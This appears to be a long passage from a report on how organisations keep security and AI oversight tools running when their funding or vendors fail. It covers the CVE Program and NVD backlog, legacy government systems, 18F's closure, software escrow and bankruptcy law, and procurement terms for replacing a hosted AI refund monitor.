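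The two parties described the cause differently. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been no funding issue, only "a contract administration issue" that CISA resolved in time. Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that someone had to look for the money. Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency can have money and still fail to commit it before a deadline. A larger budget wouldn't prevent a repeat if the problem was late paperwork.

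### Back-ups and the new contract

Several organisations prepared for another lapse. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes three of these efforts:

- Members of the security community created the CVE Foundation to look for ways of running the programme without relying on one government.
- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own system for identifying flaws.
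- The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the programme faltered.

VulnCheck's numbers could have covered a short gap but not a permanent closure. ENISA's system could outlast the American one, but if both stay in use, a flaw may have two identifiers, and somebody has to track which ones match. The CVE Foundation could take over the CVE Program, but it would need its own funding and the agreement of the hundreds of organisations that assign numbers. Its co-founder Pete Allor, who also sits on the program's board, became less keen on a separate organisation once the funding looked safer.

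CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's sources believe the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget and no longer competes with other projects for leftover money. The CVE Board (2026) heard at its January meeting that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond then.

At the same meeting, a board member again asked to see the contract, and the programme's secretariat again said it could not provide a copy. The price and end date don't appear to be public, and a freedom of information request was still unanswered in March. Users therefore know that the programme has money but not when it will next need more. The protected budget line also depends on CISA, which by March had faced budget cuts and staff losses and had been without a Senate-confirmed director for over a year.

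Congress may give the programme a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The board had raised a similar concern in January about a congressional committee's draft language. Such a law would make it harder for CISA to drop the programme quietly, but Congress would still have to fund it.

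The work is also growing quickly. The programme had published more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, with AI helping researchers find them faster. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of the records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that the plan does nothing about the growing share of records that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. The NVD used to add that information to almost every record.

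### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD, which copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by scoring the flaw's severity, classifying its cause, adding references and listing the affected products in a standard format. A scanner can compare that list with the software on a company's computers. Without the list, a scanner that relies only on the NVD may not report the flaw.

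Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. In February of that year enrichment almost stopped. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the causes back several years. The analysts worked for a contractor, and only small businesses could hold the contract. In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022. They had 19 months to find a replacement but didn't have a new contract in place until May 2024.

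The NVD lost much of its funding at about the same time. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's funding, but did not renew this support for 2024. The manager responsible for the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money because of other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds more than a month after enrichment had effectively stopped.

The gap between the two contracts was about three months, but the new analysts weren't fully trained until November 2024, so the database lacked a full team for about nine months. Estimates of how long it would take to replace a vendor should include the time new staff need to become useful.

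By the start of June 2024, about 13,000 flaws were waiting to be enriched, and NIST had promised to clear them by the end of September. To do that, it had to enrich 3,250 a month on top of the new ones arriving, or about 6,200 in total by the inspector general's calculation. NIST has never enriched more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have reached 5,300. At that rate, if new flaws kept arriving at the same pace, clearing the backlog would have taken about five and a half months. But the new analysts were still learning, NIST also gave them other tasks, and the backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025.

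Some of the delays affected flaws that attackers were already using. CISA keeps a separate list of these flaws, and civilian federal agencies have two weeks to deal with each one. The inspector general considered one weekday a reasonable time for NIST to enrich a flaw after CISA listed it, but NIST took longer for 34% of the 226 flaws examined.

The inspector general also surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD. Of those who replied, 75% relied on it less than before, but 80% still thought it provided data they couldn't get elsewhere. The 80% is more striking because people who sign such a letter are likely to be unusually dissatisfied.

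For part of this time, CISA provided a back-up. It started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, but NIST's system couldn't show which agency had supplied a piece of information, and NIST didn't want CISA's work to look like its own. NIST didn't finish changing its system and procedures until March 2025. Meanwhile, the two agencies did the same work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. In December 2024, CISA stopped listing affected products, partly because it took too long. This left NIST as the only government source of the information that automated scanners need most.

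NIST accepted all the inspector general's recommendations but called the report unfair, arguing that it neglected NIST's legal duties and the surge in reported flaws. Submissions did rise by 263% between 2020 and 2025, which helps explain why the backlog kept growing after the new team arrived. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. The surge can't explain, however, why enrichment nearly stopped in one particular month.

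### What the database now leaves out

NIST stopped trying to enrich everything on 15 April 2026. It now gives priority to flaws that meet at least one of three criteria, which SiliconANGLE (2026) lists:

- The flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers are already using. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day.
- It affects software that the federal government uses.
- It affects software that counts as critical under a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity.

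Other flaws still appear in the database, but with no date set for enrichment. Users can email NIST to ask for a particular flaw to be enriched. NIST also moved the backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely calculates a severity score if the organisation that reported the flaw has supplied one (NIST, 2026).

NIST moved the backlog to another category without analysing the flaws in it, and was open about this. The new policy is a sensible use of limited staff. If 96,000 flaws arrive in 2026 and NIST enriches as many as it did in 2025, it will cover about 44% of them, and it's better to choose which ones than to take them in order of arrival.

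But the choice leaves users of small products worse off. A start-up's filter for travel companies might meet none of the three criteria until attackers began exploiting it. A travel company would then depend on the start-up's own warnings, and if the start-up had closed, there might be nobody to write them. A company that uses such a tool should therefore check where its scanner gets its data and whether any of those sources cover the tool.

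### Old systems that lack parts or people

For its 2025 report *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, looked for the federal systems most in need of replacement. It asked 24 agencies to nominate their three worst systems and received 69 nominations. GAO scored each system on 16 characteristics, including age, running costs, vendor support and security, and then examined the 11 with the highest scores.

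Those 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had hardware or software that no vendor supported, and seven had known security holes that the agencies could not fix without modernising. GAO was looking for the worst systems, so these proportions don't describe government systems in general. Nobody knows how many old systems there are, since the White House budget office doesn't require agencies to report them.

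Four of the 11 show how differently old systems can decay:

| System | Age in years | Oldest hardware | Supported by vendors | Outdated languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation monitoring, Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | 16 years | No | No |
| Tax processing, Treasury | 51 | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Control of certain dams and power plants, Interior | 23 | 23 years | No | Yes |
| Defence contracts, Department of Defense | 60 | 2 years | Yes | Yes |

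The Treasury's tax system and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) radiation monitoring system are the same age but have different problems. The Treasury keeps replacing the tax system's hardware, and vendors still support it. But the code is in COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know. The EPA doesn't depend on scarce programmers in this way, but vendors no longer support any of the radiation system's hardware, software or operating systems.

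The radiation system is the closest of the 11 to an AI monitor, because it helps people notice a danger. If a fault stopped it from reporting some readings, the day might look normal. GAO reports that the system has known security holes that the EPA can't close without modernising it, but doesn't report that the system has missed anything. GAO withholds its name and most details for security reasons. GAO found complete modernisation plans for only three of the 11 systems, including this one. The EPA's plan runs until December 2028, so the agency expects to keep using the current system, with security holes it can't close, for more than three years after GAO's report.

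A lack of money only partly explains the old systems' problems. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining what they already have. An agency can spend large sums keeping a system running for decades without training anyone new to understand it or paying to replace it. Air traffic control has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024 GAO found that 105 of the 138 systems used by the Federal Aviation Administration were unsustainable or potentially so, because of missing spare parts, lost expertise and growing traffic. Planned replacements could take more than 12 years on average to finish.

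Replacement is slow elsewhere too. By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of the ten systems that GAO had considered most urgent in 2019. A federal fund for such work had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Eleven of those projects had saved a total of $13.5 million, and 24 expected to save $1.06 billion eventually. A project that closes a dangerous security hole could be worthwhile even if it saves no money. A bill introduced in the House in April 2026 would require agencies to list all their old systems and make five-year plans for them, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026). CGI sells this kind of work, but the list would be useful no matter who replaced the systems.

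The UK government's *State of Digital Government Review*, published in January 2025, classed 28% of central government systems as outdated in 2024, up from 26% the year before. It also found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The UK therefore has the same shortage of skills as the Treasury, even where the programming languages are modern.

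### The closure of 18F

Some US agencies got modern skills from 18F, a government team of designers and engineers that built software for them and charged for the work. The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for federal agencies, closed the team on 1 March 2025.

Former members described the closure on a website they set up afterwards. They had been helping the weather agency NOAA improve access to its data, the State Department speed up passport applications, and the tax service offer free online filing. By their account, they lost access to their computers immediately and had no chance to hand over their work. Having just lost their jobs may have affected how they described the closure, but they knew firsthand what they had been working on and how they had to leave it.

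18F usually published its code and left it with the agency that had paid for it, so its clients could keep their systems running after 18F closed, but they lost people who knew why the code worked as it did. There appears to be no public study of how those systems have fared since, so it is hard to say how much damage the closure did. The best-known project, the free tax-filing service Direct File, didn't reach the 2026 filing season because the tax service decided to end it. Its code had been sound enough to serve taxpayers in 25 states in 2025, so its end doesn't show what happens when a maintainer leaves.

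### Cancelled systems and incomplete registers

*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (Redden et al., 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had deliberately paused or cancelled, including tools for predicting crime and detecting benefit fraud. Common reasons included doubts about whether a system worked, lawsuits, investigations by journalists and criticism from civil society groups. These systems usually still had people to run them, but officials or outsiders concluded that they shouldn't be used.

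Journalists and campaigners can only question a system they know about, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The UK has required central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in the register in January 2025. The number may well have grown since then. The software worked, but a register also depends on officials in every department having time to write entries and correct them when a system changes. The date of the newest entry and a comparison with recent government AI contracts can show whether a register is being kept up to date.

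### What public ownership changes

Public ownership protects users from a sale like the one that closed Neptune to outside customers, because nobody can buy the NVD. But if a contractor does the work, the contractor can still be sold. NIST owned the database throughout, and the purchase of one small business still helped bring enrichment almost to a halt. The UK AI Security Institute has similarly relied on outside organisations to maintain Inspect Evals. Employing maintainers directly avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay, since 18F's staff were government employees and lost their jobs overnight.

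A public system also depends on someone renewing its budget, and a second funder doesn't necessarily make it safer. Suppose each of two agencies has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated. If either could pay the whole cost, the chance of losing both is only 0.25%. If the system needs both contributions, the chance of losing at least one is nearly 10%, about twice the risk with a single funder. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) effectively needed both in 2024, because NIST didn't replace the missing half until enrichment of vulnerability records had stopped. Two agencies of the same government are also likely to face cuts at the same time.

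The public bodies gave less notice than the companies did. Humanloop's customers had 53 days and Neptune's had 92, while the public learned only one day ahead that the CVE Program might stop, and 18F's clients had no warning. A company that decides to close can set a date, but an agency waiting for a renewal may hope until the last evening that the money will arrive. Users of a publicly funded tool should ask when its current contract or budget ends and start preparing several months before that date, even if everyone expects a renewal.

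Users of a public system have more ways to get problems fixed than customers of a failing start-up. An outcry helped make the CVE Program's funding a priority within hours, and an inspector general could make NIST explain what had gone wrong at the NVD. A start-up's customers can rarely demand an explanation or a rescue, so they have to rely on whatever they arranged in advance, such as the right to obtain the vendor's source code.

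## How software escrow works and when it fails

Software escrow is the usual way to give a customer a conditional right to a vendor's source code. The vendor deposits a copy with a third party, the escrow agent, who passes it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's insolvency. Almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from ordinary business software. There appears to be no public record of anyone obtaining an AI oversight tool this way.

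Customers need escrow because most vendors supply only object code, the version of a program that computers run, and withhold the source code that programmers read and edit. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers Under 11 U.S.C. §365* compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to the recipe. If the restaurant closes, any skilled chef with the recipe can still make the dish. Vendors are reluctant to share source code, partly because they earn money from maintenance and updates that only they can provide.

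### From the deposit to the release

An escrow agreement can have two or three parties. *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution* (Štorha, 2020) explains that in a two-party agreement, the vendor opens one account with the agent and adds customers to it later. In a three-party agreement, the customer also signs and can negotiate the terms, which suits expensive software written for one buyer. A start-up that sells the same gateway to 200 companies will probably offer a two-party agreement.

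Escrow fees are modest for a large buyer. DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing*, a US Defense Department training document from 2013, lists sample fees including $1,700 per deposit and $1,700 a year. ASIS International's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) puts the typical cost of escrow and testing at just under 5% of the cost of the code.

The deposit should contain everything a reasonably skilled programmer would need to rebuild and maintain the software. Besides the code, Štorha lists build instructions, configuration details, design documents and any tools the vendor wrote for its own use. The vendor also has to deposit each new version. If it releases a version every week but deposits only every three months, the copy in escrow will be more than six weeks old on average. A vendor in trouble may stop making deposits well before it closes, so the customer should ask the agent to report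 any missed deposits.

Escrow agents don't normally test deposits unless somebody pays them to. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes the standard inspection, in which staff compare the deposit with the vendor's list, for example by counting the CDs and reading their labels. Iron Mountain, which later sold its escrow business to NCC Group, offered four levels of testing beyond that. The last column of the table gives examples of what each level could miss.

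| Level of verification | What the agent does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists the files and looks for build instructions | Instructions that don't work |
| 2. Compile test | Tries to rebuild the program from the deposit | A program that builds but differs from the customer's |
| 3. Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt files with those the customer runs | Settings and data stored outside the program |
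| 4. Full usability test | Runs the rebuilt software and checks that it works | Anything the tests don't cover |

Full testing is expensive. Štorha suggests a cheaper alternative, in which the customer pays an independent contractor to watch the vendor prepare the deposit.

The parties must also agree on the release events, which entitle the customer to the deposit. *Please Release my Escrow* (2021), by the escrow agent Escode, lists three standard ones: a breach of the licence, a failure to operate in the ordinary way, and bankruptcy. Almost all the agreements Escode receives for legal review change this list. Štorha's longer list includes the sale of the vendor to one of the customer's competitors. According to Iron Mountain's *IDG research*, some agreements also provide for release when a founder or lead engineer dies or leaves. That would be a sensible term for a tool with a truck factor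 of 1.

When a customer reports a release event, the more common procedure that Raymond describes gives the vendor a fixed period to object by sending the agent "contrary instructions". If the vendor objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides settle the dispute. Under the alternative, called demand release, the agent hands over the code as soon as the customer claims a release event has occurred, and the vendor has to challenge the claim afterwards.

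The escrow agent doesn't decide who is right in a dispute. Iron Mountain generally waited for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. If it had no current address for asking whether the vendor objected, it released the code by default. Štorha, however, says that standard agreements require the vendor's explicit permission. A vendor whose staff have all left can't give permission, so the customer should make sure the agreement treats silence as consent.

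The parties can also disagree about where to resolve a dispute. In a case Štorha recounts, the software company Exari and its customer Amazon had a licence that sent disputes to court and an escrow agreement that sent them to arbitration. They disagreed about whether Exari had failed to meet its obligations, which would have been a release event. Before that question could be settled, a federal court had to decide in 2015 which clause applied. It ruled that the dispute belonged in court because the alleged failure was a breach of the licence. Amazon would have avoided this delay if both agreements had named the same forum.

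Finally, the customer needs permission to use and change the code. *Contract Corner* (2014), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this permission typically lasts as long as the original licence. The permission should also let the customer share the code with contractors, since many will have to hire somebody to work on it.

### Why the code is not enough

Štorha points out that a customer with the programmers to maintain the software would probably have written its own. The vendor's staff know the code best, but licences often forbid customers to recruit them. Štorha therefore recommends an exception that allows recruitment after a release event.

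One of Iron Mountain's customers, a publishing company, had invested in a start-up whose software brought in a healthy share of the publisher's business. When the start-up ran out of money, the publisher obtained the code from escrow and hired engineers from the start-up to keep developing it. In a second case, a healthcare organisation used a customised information system whose vendor stopped supporting it after a takeover. The organisation obtained the code and the right to develop it further.

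Iron Mountain chose these examples to promote escrow, and both customers had strong reasons to take on software development. The travel company would be less willing to hire a team of engineers for a monitor that costs it £2,000 a month. It could share a contractor with the monitor's other customers, but only if the escrow agreements let them work on the code together. In *Contract Corner*, Pillion sensibly suggests asking whether release would be an effective remedy before negotiating.

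AI coding agents probably make released code more useful now than it was for the publisher. But the customer still needs someone who can tell whether a repaired monitor detects what it should, and who will respond when it crashes at night.

### What US law gives the customer of a bankrupt vendor

In a US bankruptcy, a trustee, or the company itself under the court's supervision, can either continue ("assume") or reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. Lawyers call these executory contracts, and they usually include software licences.

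A bankrupt company's power to reject contracts once put its customers at serious risk. In the 1985 Lubrizol case, a federal appeals court let the bankrupt company Richmond Metal Finishers reject a technology licence it had granted to Lubrizol Enterprises. The court considered whether the contract was executory, meaning that both sides still had obligations under it, and whether rejecting it would benefit Richmond. It did not weigh the harm to Lubrizol, which lost the right to use the technology and could only claim damages from a company that couldn't pay its debts. The judges accepted that their decision might discourage others from dealing with businesses in financial difficulty, but they thought the law required it.

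Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence, the customer can choose to keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy, including those under any agreement "supplementary to" the licence, as long as it continues to pay any royalties. A Senate report on the law made clear that this covers escrow agreements, and VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, from Virginia's state procurement manual, advises customers to use the phrase "supplementary to" in their escrow agreements. The Supreme Court rejected the reasoning in *Lubrizol* in 2019, when it held in *Mission Product v. Tempnology*, a trademark case, that rejecting a licence does not cancel the rights already granted under it.

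A customer keeps the software after its license is rejected in bankruptcy, but Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* explains that the vendor no longer has to update it or provide later versions. An AI monitor then soon becomes outdated unless the customer finds someone else to maintain it.

Section 365(n) has two other limits that affect escrow. It covers only material that existed on the day of the bankruptcy filing, so a customer can't demand build instructions that the vendor never wrote. It also protects only customers who already hold a licence. Cooley warns that a promise of a future licence, including one that begins when the vendor goes bankrupt, will probably be unenforceable. Subscribers to a hosted service may have permission to log in but no licence to the code. Their contract should grant the licence from the first day, even if they can't collect the code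 until a release event.

Making bankruptcy itself the only release event is risky, because section 365(e) generally overrides contract terms that take effect solely because one side has gone bankrupt. Raymond found no clear ruling on whether section 365(n) makes an exception for escrow. The customer can avoid the problem by adding other release events, such as the trustee's rejection of the licence or the vendor's failure to provide support.

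The customer must also be careful how it claims the code. A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which forbids anyone to take the company's property without the court's permission. In a 1980s case about computer equipment, a buyer that cancelled its contract without that permission had to pay punitive damages. Westermeier and Warden (2010) think that collecting source code from escrow may be an exception. While the trustee is still deciding, the customer can demand in writing that the trustee either perform the contract or hand over the software it holds. The trustee must then also let the customer use any right it has to get the code from the escrow agent.

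A sale during the bankruptcy may leave the customer with a new vendor instead of the code. If the trustee assumes the contract, it can then transfer the contract to a buyer that gives adequate assurance of performance. The trustee may also sell the software itself. In 2003 an appeals court held that a bankrupt landlord could sell its property free of a tenant's rights, because nobody had formally rejected the lease. Raymond discusses the worry that courts might treat software licences the same way. The customer can ask the court to protect its interests in such a sale, but only if it knows about the sale.

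Section 365(n) applies only in US bankruptcy cases, so it generally doesn't help if the vendor becomes insolvent elsewhere. German law has no special rule for software licences, according to Štorha, and an insolvency administrator can refuse to perform a contract that the parties haven't completed. Even so, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected one customer's rights to source code in 2005. The vendor had transferred those rights before its insolvency, on a condition tied to the end of the contract rather than to the insolvency itself.

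Štorha concludes that escrow does not seem a viable way to protect a customer against a vendor's bankruptcy. That is fair for agreements that let the vendor block the release or that make bankruptcy the only release event. It seems too pessimistic for a US agreement that grants the licence in advance and lists several release events, though nobody appears to have published figures on how often such agreements succeed.

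### How many deposits are incomplete

The best-known evidence on deposit quality comes from Iron Mountain. Its FAQ reports that over 76% of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete, 92% of those it examined needed more input from the developer before they would compile, and 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. The FAQ does not date these figures or give the number of deposits. Iron Mountain's *Enterprise escrow best practices report* repeats the 76% figure, also without a sample size.

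Other Iron Mountain publications give different figures. IDG Research Services' *How to Minimize Risk with a Software Vendor ‘Prenup’* (2008), which Iron Mountain sponsored, put the share of incomplete deposits at 66%. So did Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009). An Iron Mountain product listing mentions unnamed studies that found 80–90%.

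The 66% came from Iron Mountain's own statistics, not from the survey in the same 2008 paper. That survey asked 209 people about their use of escrow (174 readers of *CIO* magazine and 35 Iron Mountain customers or prospects) and did not examine any deposits.

Iron Mountain sold verification, so it benefited from high figures and a broad definition of "incomplete". A deposit that lacks one line of instructions may count the same as one that lacks half the code. The sample is also unlikely to represent all deposits, because Iron Mountain verified only about half of them. The figures would be too high if customers paid to test their most complicated software, or too low if vendors prepared more carefully when they expected a test.

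A customer can't use these figures to work out how likely its own deposit is to be incomplete. The 92% is still a useful warning, because a deposit that needs help from the developer may be useless once the developer has gone. Customers seemed to know this. In the 2008 survey, only 21% of respondents without verification were very confident that the software would run properly if the vendor could no longer support it, compared with 47% of those with verification.

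Coding agents may have made some of these gaps less serious, since they can often work out missing build steps from the code, though not the contents of a missing database.

### Whether escrow is worth paying for

*Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) argues that businesses may not need escrow at all. Its reasons include how rarely escrowed code is released, the lifespan of the protected software and the move towards open source. It also criticises the terms that escrow agents offer, including the limits on their liability.

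The point about rarity is weak on its own, because most people who insure their house never make a claim. What matters is how much a working release would save when the customer needs one. The yearly value of escrow to a customer is roughly

V = p × r × u × L

where p is the yearly chance of a release event, r is the chance that the customer receives the deposit in time, u is the chance that the deposit is usable, and L is the loss that a usable deposit would prevent. Suppose p is 5%, r is 80% and L is £200,000. If u is only 24%, which assumes that every deposit Iron Mountain called incomplete was useless, escrow is worth £1,920 a year. If verification raises u to 80%, the value rises to £6,400. With these invented figures, a customer could reasonably pay up to about £4,500 a year for verification.

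Mezrich's point about the life of the software applies more strongly to oversight tools because their short useful life lowers L. For these tools, an escrow release mainly gives the customer time to find a replacement.

Escrow also gives the customer bargaining power while the vendor is still in business. Raymond notes that customers often see it as leverage in disputes about support, because a vendor that neglects them risks having to release its code. In the 2008 paper, an Iron Mountain executive says that customers mostly fear that a vendor will close, but that loss of support has led to more releases of code. The threat only works on a vendor that still values its code and its customers, so it is much less effective against a start-up whose founders have already accepted jobs elsewhere.

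### What changes for a hosted service

Subscribers to a hosted service have no working copy to use while they look for programmers. Iron Mountain therefore advises them to include details of the operating environment in the deposit and to arrange access to their own data.

Many vendors doubt that this is enough. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Placing SaaS Escrow*, one company lawyer reports refusing escrow requests because it was "nearly impossible" for outsiders to run former employers' full hosted products. The difficulty is real, though vendors also have a reason to discourage escrow. A hosted monitor may depend on a dozen cloud services, and its engineers may have set some of them up by hand.

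The most complete arrangement is a running copy of the service. In its marketing, Escrow London describes an airline in the Middle East that relied on a hosted booking system whose vendor went bankrupt. Escrow London had maintained a replica of the system, which it kept running for three months before giving the airline the source code, setup scripts, and databases. Three months would be long enough for many customers to switch to another tool. Alternatively, the escrow agent can hold access to the vendor's cloud account and pay the bills, although using that access during a bankruptcy might breach the automatic stay.

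Release events in traditional agreements typically include a vendor's failure to maintain the software. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner* (2017) points out that for a hosted service, they may also need to include a failure to keep the service available.

### A deposit for a hosted AI monitor

Suppose the travel company subscribes to a start-up's hosted monitor, which uses a language model to look for suspicious refunds. The company negotiates a three-party escrow agreement that requires the start-up to make a deposit every month. The table shows what the start-up should deposit and what it can't.

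| Part of the monitor | What goes into the deposit | What cannot go in |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code and the exact version of every library | Commercial components that the start-up may not pass on |
| Model | The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if the start-up has the right to share them | Another company's model; the deposit can only record its name, version and settings |
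| Prompts | The full instructions that the model receives | Later changes that the start-up has not yet written |
| Thresholds | The default values and the travel company's own | Adjustments that the start-up's staff make by hand |
| Labelled test data | Past refunds marked as honest or fraudulent, with the live monitor's score for each | Other customers' records |
| Running environment | Scripts that set up the servers, and a list of outside services | The start-up's accounts with those services |
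| Build steps | Instructions that an outsider has followed successfully | The engineers' experience |

The travel company should also receive its own logs regularly, without waiting for a release event, because it may need them even if it never rebuilds the monitor. The start-up should leave passwords and keys out of the deposit, since they would attract thieves. The travel company would open its own accounts instead.

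Escrow is most troublesome when the monitor relies on an outside model that only its developer can run, because the deposit is then useful only while that developer offers the model and accepts the travel company as a customer. The company could open an account with the developer in advance and check that it can use the same version. If the developer has retired that version, the company will need the labelled data to set thresholds for a new model.

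The ordinary levels of verification could miss a serious fault in this deposit. Suppose a contractor rebuilds the monitor on a clean computer, using only the deposit, and tests it on 2,000 past refunds, of which 100 were fraudulent:

| Version of the monitor | Fraudulent refunds flagged | Honest refunds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | 90 of 100 | 40 of 1,900 |
| Rebuilt copy | 71 of 100 | 22 of 1,900 |
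| Rebuilt copy after correction | 90 of 100 | 40 of 1,900 |

In this invented example, the code was complete and compiled without errors. But the start-up had set the travel company's threshold to 0.7 in its own database, and the deposit contained only the default of 0.8. An inventory, a compile test and a binary comparison would have missed the difference. A usability test would have caught it only if it measured detection rates.

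The contractor should also compare the two versions refund by refund, because equal totals can hide errors that cancel out. Some language models give slightly different answers each time, so the agreement should state how many differences are acceptable. The contractor can estimate a fair limit by running the live monitor twice on the same refunds.

### The deposit in an insolvency

Suppose the start-up goes bankrupt in the United States and stops paying its cloud provider, which switches the monitor off after five days. The escrow agreement gives the start-up ten days to object to a release, and a contractor then needs 20 days to get the rebuilt monitor working. If nobody objects, the travel company is without the monitor for 25 days. If the trustee objects, the gap could last for months.

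A replica run by the escrow agent could keep the monitoring going, provided the agreement lets the escrow agent start it before the objection period ends. Otherwise the travel company has to decide whether to stop the refunds or let the AI agent pay them unmonitored. Section 365(n) would let the company keep using the code if it already had a licence, but would not make the trustee keep the servers running.

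### The deposit after a sale and closure

A closure like Humanloop's might not meet an escrow agreement's conditions for releasing the code. If the vendor is solvent and its contract lets it end the service with notice, the customer may be unable to claim bankruptcy or breach. The customer could argue that the vendor has ceased to operate in the ordinary way, but the vendor could dispute this. Even if the customer won and received the code, its right to use it might have ended with its subscription.

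The travel company can prevent this by making a closure announcement a release event and securing the right to use the code for, say, two years afterwards. Humanloop's customers had 53 days' notice by email. With that much notice, the same ten-day objection period and 20-day rebuild would leave 23 days to run the old and new monitors side by side. However, the company might not be able to recruit the vendor's engineers, because another firm may already have hired some of them, as happened at Humanloop.

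A buyer that wants the technology for itself will probably dislike these terms and may offer less for the start-up. The start-up therefore has a reason to refuse them, especially when a small customer asks for them.

### An abandoned open-source tool

If the monitor is open source, depositing its code with an agent adds almost nothing. Lucidworks' *Open Source Escrow to the Rescue* presents open source as a form of escrow. A customer can build and test an open-source program at any time, without waiting for a release event or going to court.

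The public code may not include everything the travel company needs. A project can publish its program but keep the model weights or labelled data private, and an escrow agreement could cover those parts. An escrow agent could also hold the login for the project's release account so that a successor could publish fixes under the original name. But attackers would then have another place to steal the login from, and the agent would have to decide which of several volunteers to trust.

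For most open-source tools, the customer would do better to spend the escrow fee on maintenance. The Defense Department's sample fees for one deposit and one year total $3,400, enough to pay an engineer for a few days to build the tool from its public code, run the detection test and write down whatever was missing.

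## Which procurement terms let a buyer replace an oversight tool

Source code from escrow can keep an old tool running for a while, but most customers will eventually need a new one. How quickly they can switch depends on what they arranged when they bought the old one. An exit plan is a customer's tested procedure for moving to another supplier, and it works much better if the contract supports it.

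Suppose the travel company is about to subscribe to a start-up's hosted monitor for £2,000 a month. The table lists the checks and terms that would help the company replace the monitor later, in the order it would deal with them. The costs are rough guesses for a purchase of this size.

| Check or term | Losses it helps with | Likely cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking how critical the tool is | All | An afternoon |
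| Checking the vendor's staff and finances | Closure, end of a grant | A day or two each year |
| Open data formats | Sale, closure, neglect | A few days to set up regular exports |
| Right to self-host | Sale, closure | Servers, and engineers who can run the tool |
| Long notice | Sale, planned closure | Possibly a higher price |
| Terms for a sale of the vendor | Sale | Little money, but some bargaining power |
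| Help with moving | Sale, planned closure | A fee, unless the law forbids one |
| Rehearsed switch | All, including a hijacked release account | About £16,000 in the example below |

### Before signing

A buyer should first rank its tools by how much oversight it would lose without each one, because few tools justify the cost of every other term. A monitor that catches fraudulent refunds belongs near the top if nothing else would catch them, and a chart of last week's response times near the bottom. Price is a poor basis for the ranking because a free open-source filter may be the only check on what an agent tells customers.

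Financial firms have to rank their suppliers by importance. The EU's *DORA regulation* (Digital Operational Resilience Act, 2022) applies its strictest terms to services that support a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. In Britain, banks and insurers follow *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (SS2/21), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. The PRA doesn't normally count open-source software or ready-made machine-learning models as outsourcing. But if such a tool is important or risky enough, the PRA expects controls as strong as those for an outsourced service of equal importance.

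Next, the travel company should ask how many people can repair the monitor and how long the start-up's money will last. A start-up that has £1.8 million and loses £150,000 a month will run out in 12 months, or in nine if a customer paying £50,000 a month leaves. The company should also ask which other firms the monitor depends on, such as the developer of its judge model. The PRA wants vendors to keep up-to-date lists of their subcontractors for the same reason.

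These checks predict bankruptcy better than they predict a sale, because a large company might want to buy a healthy start-up with a talented team.

### What to put in the contract

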